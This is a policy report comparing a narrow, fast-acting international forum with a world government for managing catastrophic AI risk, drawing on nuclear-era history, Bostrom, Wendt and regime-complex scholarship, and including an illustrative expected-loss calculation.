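# A narrow, fast-acting international forum or a world government for managing catastrophic AI risk

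## What lies between a world government and no coordination?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The harm could come from misuse, accidents, or systems acting on their own. Proposals for handling this risk internationally range from a world government, with power over every state on most subjects, to a small specialised body that deals only with the gravest AI dangers. Many existing institutions fall between a world government and no coordination, but most have little power over AI.

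Governments first took up the danger together in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology (quoted in Natorski, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Such harm can cross borders. A pathogen designed with AI help in one country can infect people in the next, and anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model from anywhere. Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), point out that only a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems, but access to many models is hard to contain within borders. A state can therefore regulate its own companies strictly and still be harmed by AI from a country with laxer rules.

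Rivalry makes this worse. Suppose two companies in two countries each believe that three more months of testing would make a new system much safer. A company that waits alone bears the full disadvantage of the delay but gets only part of the safety, because its rival releases a system without the extra testing. Both may therefore release early, even though each would prefer that both wait. Governments have the same incentive when they regard AI as a source of military and economic strength. Klein and Patrick expect competition among major powers and among leading companies to work against any attempt at global regulation.

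### The designs and how they differ

In this report, a world government is a single authority with final, enforceable power over all states across many areas of policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for any world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which he thinks could solve coordination problems that a divided world cannot. A world government would be a singleton, but so would one state or alliance that dominated all the others without any constitution or vote.

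Existing international bodies coordinate states but fall far short of a world government. A universal organisation, such as the United Nations, is open to all states and has nearly all of them as members. A minilateral body brings together only the few states needed to solve a problem. The coming sections examine a narrow forum, meaning a standing international body with few members or a small deciding core, a mandate limited to catastrophic AI risk, and procedures for deciding quickly.

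These designs differ in at least four ways: the range of subjects they cover, the number of members, the power to compel, and the time they need to decide. Ranking them on a single scale from weak to strong would hide these differences. The table compares six designs, two of which do not exist, on all four dimensions.

| Design | Range of subjects | Members | Power to compel | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
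| World government (hypothetical) | Many areas of policy | All states | Final and enforceable | Unknown; depends on its constitution |
| UN Security Council | International peace and security | 15, five of them with a veto | Binding decisions, sanctions, authorisation of force | Hours or days if no veto-holder objects; otherwise no decision |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Civil nuclear energy and checks against its military use | About 180, with a board of 35 | Inspects under agreements that states have signed; refers breaches to the Security Council | Regular board meetings through the year, special ones at short notice |
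| G7 | Whatever its leaders choose | Seven states, with the European Union attending | None in law | Yearly summit; a call between leaders can take days to arrange |
| Major Economies Forum | Energy and climate | 17 in 2010 | None in law | When a host convenes it |
| Narrow forum (proposed) | Catastrophic AI risk | Few, or a small deciding core | Disputed: from a duty to report up to an order to stop | Days or weeks |

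People call both the IAEA and the G7 "narrow", but the word can mean few subjects or few members. The IAEA has a limited mandate and nearly universal membership, while the G7 has seven member states and no fixed limit on its subjects.

A forum can be narrow in the subjects it covers or in the states it admits, and the arguments for each are different. A short list of subjects makes a body easier to accept, because a state that opens its largest data centres to inspectors has agreed to nothing about taxes, migration or war. It also limits the damage if someone captures the body. Neither benefit depends on how many states belong. A short list of members makes bargaining easier and probably quicker, but it shuts most of the world out of decisions that may affect it. The proposed forum is narrow in both ways, so its advocates have to justify each separately. Showing that an AI body should deal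 only with catastrophic risk does not show that seven or seventeen governments should run it.

A designer also cannot freely combine entries from the table's columns. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, sorts AI governance by five dimensions, including centralisation, the strength of monitoring and enforcement, and breadth of scope, and warns that they are linked, so some combinations are more workable than others. The Security Council comes closer than any other existing body in the table to combining worldwide reach, binding power and speed, but this required giving five states a veto. The Major Economies Forum has few members and a narrow focus but no legal power, so small size and focus do not by themselves give a body power over its members.

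### Regime complexes

For many problems, states have set up several bodies without putting anyone in charge of them all. Political scientists call the result a regime complex. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) adopts Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written down or merely understood, around which expectations converge in some area of international relations.

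Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a continuum from a fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to a scatter of institutions with no core and hardly any links between them. Regime complexes, which are sets of linked narrow regimes with no overall architecture, sit around the middle. Where a problem ends up on the continuum depends on interests, power, information and beliefs. Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive regime only when essentially all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad area. Trade came close to this for decades because membership of the world trade agreement brought large benefits that were easy to extend to every member.

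The UN climate convention has nearly universal membership, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Governments tried smaller groups instead. The George W. Bush administration set up a six-country partnership on low-carbon technology, found it too small, and in 2007 created the sixteen-member group that became the Major Economies Forum. The G20, a group of large economies that began as a forum of finance ministers, had energy as one of 17 agenda items at its 2009 Pittsburgh summit. It made little progress on greenhouse gases in general but agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had cut greenhouse gases more than Kyoto had.

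Keohane and Victor conclude from this record that a regime complex can work better than any politically feasible comprehensive regime, particularly in adapting to new knowledge. They are comparing the complex with a treaty that states would actually sign, which is a much lower standard than the best treaty anyone could draft. They also require the parts of the complex to be coherent, effective and accountable, among other things, and loose coupling doesn't guarantee any of these.

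Their continuum measures how integrated the institutions on one issue are, not how much power they have over states in general. A perfectly integrated climate treaty with strict penalties would be at the far end but would still be nothing like a world government, because it would leave defence, taxation and almost everything else to states. The same would be true of a single, powerful AI agency. Opponents of such an agency sometimes argue as if they were resisting a world government, without explaining how the agency would become one.

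In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. According to Klein and Patrick, the search for a single institution had faded less than a year later. They expect a regime complex instead, a set of institutions in which none has authority over the others and states can design each part for its own purpose. Membership can vary with the task. Work on shared scientific understanding or on spreading the benefits of AI may require universal membership, while some other tasks may be feasible only in a coalition whose members share objectives, have the relevant AI capabilities or can move faster than a universal body.

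Klein and Patrick acknowledge that without a central coordinator, initiatives can duplicate one another or leave gaps, and it is hard to hold any government to account. A dissatisfied state can also go "forum shopping", turning to whichever body suits it or founding a rival one. They think this is especially likely between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China. *Fragmentation and the Future* weighs a central body's efficiency and political power against the risk that it will be slow and brittle.

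A narrow forum would join this complex rather than replace it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and grouped them into seven models, from scientific panels to joint research laboratories. The narrow forum draws mainly on two of these models, the enforcement of standards or restrictions and the response to emergencies. Its legal form is open, and Maas and Villalobos distinguish formal organisations with a founding document, treaty bodies with a small secretariat, and informal groups such as the G7. They note that informal groups can often set policy sooner because their members already roughly agree. A forum containing both Washington and Beijing, though small, may not match the G7's pace because its two main members would not start out in agreement.

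### Where frontier AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train and run them on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that supply the calculations, and very few places have much of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated, largely from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

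AI compute is similarly concentrated when counted by owner, though the Chinese share is smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

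Counts of models are less lopsided. In Stanford HAI's count, American institutions produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five, while the United Kingdom, France and Canada produced one each. A model can qualify as "notable" through historical significance or heavy citation without being at the frontier, so these numbers probably overstate how many countries could build a catastrophically dangerous system. Industry produced over 90% of the models counted.

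A forum of a handful of governments could therefore cover most of the relevant hardware. But the location of the chips has no bearing on who benefits and who gets hurt.

### Who would do the designing

The fullest recent treatment of these questions is *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI and co-author of the review of 49 proposals. Its abstract on the institute's website names three kinds of change that any global arrangement has to survive: changes in how people use AI and what effects it has, in international law as AI alters it, and in the politics of the regime complex. Maas prefers many centres of governance to one. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains that he thinks a plural system adapts better to fast technical change. Rayón-Viña also describes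 the procedure Maas offers instead of a blueprint: examine where a new regime might come from and whether it is politically viable, map the existing institutions, track whether they are drifting apart or together, assess the effects, and then work out how to improve the whole.

Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, thinks this leaves out the hardest part. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and no mention of an architect. He objects that explaining why "we" need global governance of AI doesn't explain why the people with power over it would create any. Most states have had little part in the governance that exists. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred other states were party to none. (Chesterman was principal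 researcher for the UN advisory body that published the estimate.) He reports that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit that year, they were unwilling to create or fund an ambitious new institution.

His larger point is that a few private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted at the 2024 summit, UN members committed to bringing their digital technology laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. None of the four dimensions in the table covers this corporate control. A forum could have the right members, the right mandate and a 48-hour voting rule and still not learn of a dangerous system until a company chose to disclose it.

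Rayón-Viña makes a related complaint, that the book has little on who gains and who loses from each reform, or on why those who profit from opacity would accept restraint. Maas partly answers this in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, where he argues that a regime need not be a centralised worldwide treaty to count as governance or to work, and that what is politically possible for a technology has shifted suddenly before. Chesterman would agree that such shifts happen, but he thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis. His examples are the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, the United Nations, which followed the Second, and the IAEA, which came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible.

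The criticism applies less to a narrow forum than to global governance at large, because the forum's "we" is fairly easy to name. It is the few governments whose territory holds the chips and the companies. Chesterman himself stresses that states still control markets and strategic inputs, and cites American limits on chip exports. Those governments lack a reason to use that power jointly. In mid-2026, after Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview, cybersecurity worries led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The scheme was national, voluntary for the companies, and relied on a classified benchmarking process that other governments cannot readily check.

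## What is the case for a world government, and what counts against it?

The governments that host the chips and the AI companies will act together only if each has its own reason to. A world government could act without waiting for them to agree. If it banned the training of a dangerous system, it could enforce the ban in every country, including those that had opposed it, and companies could not escape it by moving abroad. Opponents fear this same power, because an authority strong enough to stop any state could also oppress everyone, with nobody left outside to intervene. Both arguments are older than AI and took their modern form after 1945, when the danger was the atomic bomb.

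### The movement after 1945

In "Einstein on the Atomic Bomb" (*Atlantic Monthly*, November 1945), Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and commit their military strength to it. It would have authority over military matters and one further power, to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He admitted that he feared a world government's tyranny, but he feared another war more. Bertrand Russell likewise argued in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946) that only an international authority with a monopoly on major weapons could keep the peace. While the United States alone had the bomb, he was willing to press the Soviet Union hard to join, even at some risk of war.

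Both men proposed a world government to control military force, not to run things like schools. But whoever holds all the serious weapons can settle other matters too, and the second power Einstein proposed already extended to how countries governed themselves.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American government's own proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American officials and experts had written that spring. Both would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear fission and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, as Hatz recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union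 wanted a ban on the bombs first. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

Two of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed on nuclear history's lessons for AI offer explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. The explanations are compatible, but the second is more discouraging for AI, because better diplomacy might have eased the secrecy and tension but could not have made the plan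 look fair to the side that was behind.

The Baruch Plan, often cited as the nearest the world has come to a world government, covered only nuclear technology, so its mandate was narrow but its powers were very deep. Its failure therefore counts against a powerful international AI agency at least as much as against a world state. More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up a monopoly. Proposals that would normally have seemed naive got a hearing because of the shock of the bomb.

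### A world state as the end of history

The movement faded as the Cold War intensified. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that world government was returning to mainstream scholarship on international relations, and gives the theorist Alexander Wendt as its leading example. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) predicts a world state rather than advocating one. He follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would therefore require three changes: states would stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about force.

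Wendt's prediction rests on two processes, the first of which is military. States with no authority above them cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so they arm, and each has an incentive to get better weapons. Over time war becomes more destructive, and a state has to be larger to protect its people. Wendt draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. Hobbes argued that individuals need a common power because even the weak can kill the strong, and Deudney thinks missiles have put states in nearly the same position.

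Wendt concedes that this is not enough. Mutual deterrence makes a nuclear stand-off bearable, so states may prefer it to losing their sovereignty. Even if all would be safer under a common power, none can trust the others enough to disarm before that power exists. He therefore adds a second process, the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to acknowledge them as having rights, but in a world of sovereign states foreigners lack this recognition, and a state may kill them in war because of their nationality. Those who lack recognition resist, and suppressing them takes considerable resources. Wendt expects the struggle to move the world from mutual enmity to respect for sovereignty, then to a general renunciation of war, then to collective defence, and finally to a world state.

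As evidence that a world state is inevitable, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. The trend is striking, but we have only one world history to observe, and the number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) objected that a world state is not inevitable because human choice still matters. Wendt (2015) was still defending the thesis twelve years after publishing it.

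The dispute over whether a world state is inevitable has little bearing on AI because the timescale is so long. Wendt guessed in 2003 that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he says his theory doesn't depend on the date. His description of that state is more useful. Member countries could keep their own economies, cultures, local politics and even armies, provided they accepted binding decisions about the use of force. He suggests that a completed European Union on a global scale would qualify. Such a state would have much less power than a government with the final say in many areas of policy.

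### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom has made the case most carefully. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) expects a singleton to solve coordination problems, including arms races that could end in extinction and the risk that one state or small group gains a decisive technology and uses it against everyone else.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom turns this into an argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics or confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and someone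 would always be willing to use it.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people keep inventing, they will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. The world is in that condition now. States cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a crime that almost everyone abhors. No mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake. Most people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
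3. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and changing people's motives would give only partial protection.
4. Where individuals or small groups can do the damage, stopping them may require extremely effective preventive policing inside every state.
5. Where states have strong incentives to do the damage, or to tolerate it, stopping them requires strong global governance.
6. Both capacities take years to build, and a new danger may give very little warning, so it is risky to wait until the danger is plain.
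7. There is therefore a reason to build both capacities in advance, and the reason is stronger the more likely premise 1 is to be true.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether premise 1 is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his two remedies because he considers them well known, and he does not say whether the world should adopt either remedy.

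The third premise matters more than it seems to. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion. If a single user is enough to devastate civilisation, halving the number of potential users still leaves too many.

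The fourth premise is the most alarming. To show what very thorough policing could look like, he describes a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. It would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of the world's output.

The argument faces objections even before the question of government arises. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one participant points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Another replies that Bostrom would agree, and that he analyses surveillance rather than prescribing it for everything. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*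 (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Which premises need a world government

The first three premises describe the world and include no call for an institution. Of the rest, the fifth fits frontier AI most closely at present. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could give powerful states reasons to act destructively, and he describes a developer in a race who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. To prevent this, the leading states need a reliable agreement on one technology. He says explicitly that the governance he has in mind has to work only where failure would be devastating, and need not make states cooperate on many other issues.

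The fourth premise comes closer to requiring authority over everyone. Suppose a dangerous model has leaked and one person could use it to design a pandemic. Good policing in 190 countries would not make up for one country that lacked it. Bostrom compares a country that refuses surveillance because it values privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Somebody would have to compel that country to accept surveillance, but only for one kind of crime, and the other states could do this together without a common government.

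Premise 6 is the only one that favours a general capacity over a specialised one. If nobody can predict which technology will be the black ball, treaties on the known dangers will not cover the next one. But governments already recognise AI as a possible source of catastrophe. The premise therefore supports building a capacity to manage AI soon, but it does not show that the same capacity must also cover biology, weapons in space and later technologies.

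None of the premises, then, requires a world government with power over many areas of policy. An advocate still has a good reply, which is that enforcing even a narrow mandate takes broad power. An authority that could force Washington or Beijing to shut down a data centre would need more force than either of them, and it could use that force over trade or borders as well, though its charter might forbid this. Bostrom even accepts that, as far as this argument goes, one dominant superpower could impose the solution in an emergency. He has also noted that a lead in AI could produce such a power without anyone having planned a world government. Anyone who argues for this kind of force has to address the risk of tyranny.

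### Despotism, and whether it would last

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a world monarchy. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed what was good in people and then collapsed into anarchy. John Rawls followed Kant in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), writing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as its regions fought for their freedom. This is one reason his theory sets out principles for relations between peoples rather than a constitution for a world state.

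Wendt identifies three doubts about world government in Kant: nobody could enforce political authority over the whole globe, states would not surrender their sovereignty, and the result would be despotic. He answers the first by arguing that technology now lets a government project force anywhere on the planet. But this makes the third doubt more serious, because Kant expected a world despotism to fail from its inability to keep control at a distance, and modern surveillance and weapons could give a despot that control.

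Wendt and Bostrom disagree about how long a world despotism could last. Wendt thinks that a world empire which denied its subjects recognition would break up because they would eventually revolt. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable by preventing any internal challenge. Wendt's mechanism works only if people can organise a revolt, and he admits that unequal societies have survived for long periods by combining force with habits of obedience. The history of empires doesn't show how a revolt would fare against cheap, automated monitoring of everybody, and this uncertainty is a strong argument for caution.

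In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan's main concern is that totalitarian rule under a world government could be permanent. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan fears that a world government would face less pressure to change because it would have no richer neighbour to fall behind and no freer one for its people to envy.

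In a passage that he reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. This figure takes into account futures in which no world government forms, so the chance of lasting tyranny if one does form must be higher. If the chance of any world government forming in that period were 25%, his figure would imply a 20% chance that it became a lasting tyranny. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by legal scholars, guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding is "far less than 50%", but considers even a small risk serious.

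Bostrom lists several ways outsiders restrain bad governments. Rivals can overtake a state that stagnates, or invade it. Its people can leave. Technology and science can arrive from elsewhere, and a better-run country can serve as a model for reformers. None of this would help people under a bad singleton. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports globalisation, gives special weight to the ability to leave. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, he argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He also argues that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a global government.

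History only partly supports this emphasis on outsiders. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule, but the changes after Stalin and Mao began when the dictator died. A world dictator would die too, but what a successor does next may still depend on rivals. Deng could see how rich Japan and Singapore had become, and the last Soviet leaders knew how far they had fallen behind the West. A successor who ruled the whole planet would have no such comparison. The loss of outsiders therefore probably makes tyranny longer rather than certain, which is still a serious problem if the concern is whether it would ever end.

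### One set of mistakes

A well-meaning world government could also be wrong. Bostrom calls it a possible single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Its distance from ordinary people could also make it slow to act and less legitimate.

With AI, the same problem could arise even without capture. If a world authority approved a safety test that missed a serious flaw, every developer would rely on that test, and no foreign regulator would be trying a different one. But having many regulators also adds risk when one failure can harm everyone. Twenty separate regulators, each with a 1% chance of letting a catastrophe through, would together run a risk of about 18%. Countries can learn from one another's mistakes in school policy because those mistakes are survivable. A single careful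 standard is easier to defend for the few decisions where a mistake might not be survivable.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep different societies inside it, partly to preserve this kind of learning. Federal countries already do this. But a singleton's central authority could end that variety, whereas independent states can take different approaches without anyone's permission.

### Limits, divided powers and republics

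Defenders of world government answer that these objections assume a badly designed one. National governments also have enough force to enslave their citizens, but constitutions, courts and elections often prevent it. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, adds that critics forget to weigh the risks of government against those of anarchy.

Wendt's design for a world government would let countries keep their national armies and use them to carry out joint decisions, so there would be no single world army. For surveillance, Bostrom suggests a system that operates only when several independent parties give permission, and that shows each official no more than the case requires. He doesn't claim to know how likely this is to work. He also quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once built, is hard to dismantle and could come under the control of people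 who would abuse it.

Deudney develops the fullest republican answer in *Bounding Power* (2007). He treats both anarchy and despotism as dangers and looks for arrangements in which members restrain one another without creating a master. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on each other and set up a central government with limited powers, but they kept their own militias, so the central government could not easily subdue them all. For nuclear weapons, he similarly favours far-reaching mutual arms control over a world army with its own arsenal.

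This is attractive and partly answers Kant, but any arrangement that lets members resist a tyrannical centre will also let them resist a legitimate order to shut down a dangerous AI project. The American states that kept their own forces were able to leave in 1861, and the union held together only through a civil war, after which the centre was considerably stronger. Lowering the risk of tyranny in this way therefore brings back some of the risk of catastrophe.

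### The years and the consent

A world government could form only if the states it would govern agreed to it or were forced into it by war. Several of those states have nuclear weapons, including the United States, whose present government rejects global authority even over AI alone. Bostrom writes that such agreements come slowly because negotiators have to explain the need, answer objections and settle details, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. The Cold War powers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat and spent more than ten trillion dollars on the means of waging it, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

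He uses this history to argue for starting early, but it could equally support the opposite conclusion. If states could not agree to scrap one type of weapon, they are unlikely to agree to a government above all of them, and trying might use up years that could have gone into a smaller agreement. Force would be quicker only for a state that was already dominant. Bostrom acknowledges that using force to create a singleton could be very costly and dangerous against rivals with real power, and the attempt could start a great-power war.

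### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Einstein feared both tyranny and war, and chose to risk the one he feared less. A calculation with invented numbers shows what that choice depends on. Suppose that with no new institution the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%. A world government would reduce it to 4%, but would have a chance *t* of becoming a permanent tyranny. A narrow forum would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 6%, but would have a smaller chance, *f*, of leading to permanent tyranny.

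Let the catastrophe count as a loss of 1, and permanent tyranny as a loss of *k*. If *k* is 2, tyranny is twice as bad. Treating the two outcomes as separate, the expected losses are:

- world government: 0.04 + *k* × *t*
- narrow forum: 0.06 + *k* × *f*

The world government is the better choice when *k* × (*t* − *f*) is less than 0.02, because its risk of catastrophe is two percentage points lower than the forum's. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad (*k* = 1), its risk of tyranny must therefore be less than two percentage points above the forum's. The table gives the limit on *t* for other values of *k*, with *f* set at 0.5%.

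| Badness of permanent tyranny (catastrophe = 1) | Extra risk of tyranny that a world government can carry | Highest *t* at which it matches the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 points | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 4.5% |
| 1 | 2 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1 point | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.2 points | 0.7% |

If *t* is 10%, which is one way to read "far less than 50%", the world government is the better choice only for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is less than about a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. If *t* is 1%, it is the better choice even for someone who thinks tyranny is three times as bad.

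The value of *k* depends heavily on what "catastrophe" means. Civilisation could recover from the devastation that Bostrom defines, so a tyranny that never ended might well be worse. On that view, *k* is above 1 and the forum is usually the better choice. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would put *k* below 1, because people under a tyranny are at least alive and might one day be free. Others think endless oppression would be worse than extinction. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to choose the forum or a world government.

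A world government outperforms doing nothing much more easily than it outperforms the forum. With *k* at 1 and *t* at 4%, its expected loss is 8%, compared with 10% for a world with no new institution and no risk of tyranny, and 6.5% for the forum. Advocates of world government often compare it only with doing nothing, as Einstein did when he compared it with more wars.

Defenders of a world government would do better to dispute *f*. A forum too weak to stop a race might let one state or company win it and then dominate everyone else. Bostrom makes the related point that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of a sudden technological lead. If a weak forum and a carefully designed world government both carry a 3% chance of ending in tyranny, the tyranny terms cancel and the world government comes out ahead whatever the value of *k*. The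 choice then depends on whether the forum can restrain its strongest members.

The calculation so far is based on both institutions existing from the first day. Suppose the 10% risk is spread evenly over a hundred years, the forum starts work after five years, and neither institution carries any risk of tyranny. The forum then leaves a total risk of 6.2%. A world government that starts after 50 years leaves 7%, because half the danger has passed before it exists. To beat the forum, the world government must be running within about 37 years. If it arrived in about 2103, at the early end of Wendt's guess, it would leave a risk of about 8.6%. If the whole 10% falls within the next twenty years, the world government must be running within ten to beat the forum.

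## Why might a few states agree where nearly two hundred cannot?

A narrow forum can start work sooner than a world government only if its founders agree within a few years. Advocates expect them to because a handful of governments have fewer objections to settle than 193 do, and there is some historical support for this view. But the governments that matter most for AI are among the hardest to persuade, and a small group that leaves out one dangerous actor may achieve very little.

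Negotiators usually face a trade-off between an agreement's breadth, the number of states it covers, and its depth, how much it requires each state to change what it does. Almost any government will sign a declaration that AI should be safe, because signing doesn't require it to change anything. Far fewer would sign a treaty that let foreign inspectors into their largest data centres and obliged them to halt a training run on request.

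In *Minilateralism*, the columnist Moisés Naím proposed in 2009 that governments stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead bring together the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem. He called this the problem's "magic number" and put it at about 20 for trade and for climate change, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. The G20 accounted for 85% of the world's economy, and the 20 largest polluters for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. Other countries could join later if they accepted the rules. Naím (2013) granted that excluded countries have a point when they call this undemocratic, but thought excluding them might be better than the catastrophes that inaction would bring.

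His figures suit climate change, where countries that produce 75% of emissions can make a good part of the needed cuts by themselves. An agreement that covered 75% of the world's AI developers might not be nearly enough to manage catastrophic risk.

### The record of central bodies

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp ask whether states should put AI under one international body or several. They use the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to assess six considerations. A narrow forum would be the central body for its subject but have few members, so their evidence supports some parts of the design and counts against others.

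One argument for a central body is that it would have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Its members resolved this conflict only decades later, in the Kigali Amendment. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp concede that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support, and that their power may simply have been American power exercised through institutions. A new AI body would not gain that kind of power just by being the only one.

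Taking part in one body also costs governments less than taking part in several. Hundreds of environmental agreements overlap, and governments have to pay for travel, monitoring and reports for each one. Lawyers call this "treaty congestion", and poorer states struggle to keep up. Separate AI bodies would also compete for scarce machine-learning experts. A narrow forum would be one more body to attend, but only for a few governments, most of which could easily afford it.

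Central bodies are slow to set up, particularly large ones. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of small groups. Cihon, Maas and Kemp add that agreements on new technology are especially hard when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Both conditions hold for AI, and limiting the talks to states with large stakes would help only with the first.

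A central body may be unable to change once it is established. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and the paper cites undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Powerful states and companies can capture a system of many separate bodies in a different way, because only they can send people to every meeting.

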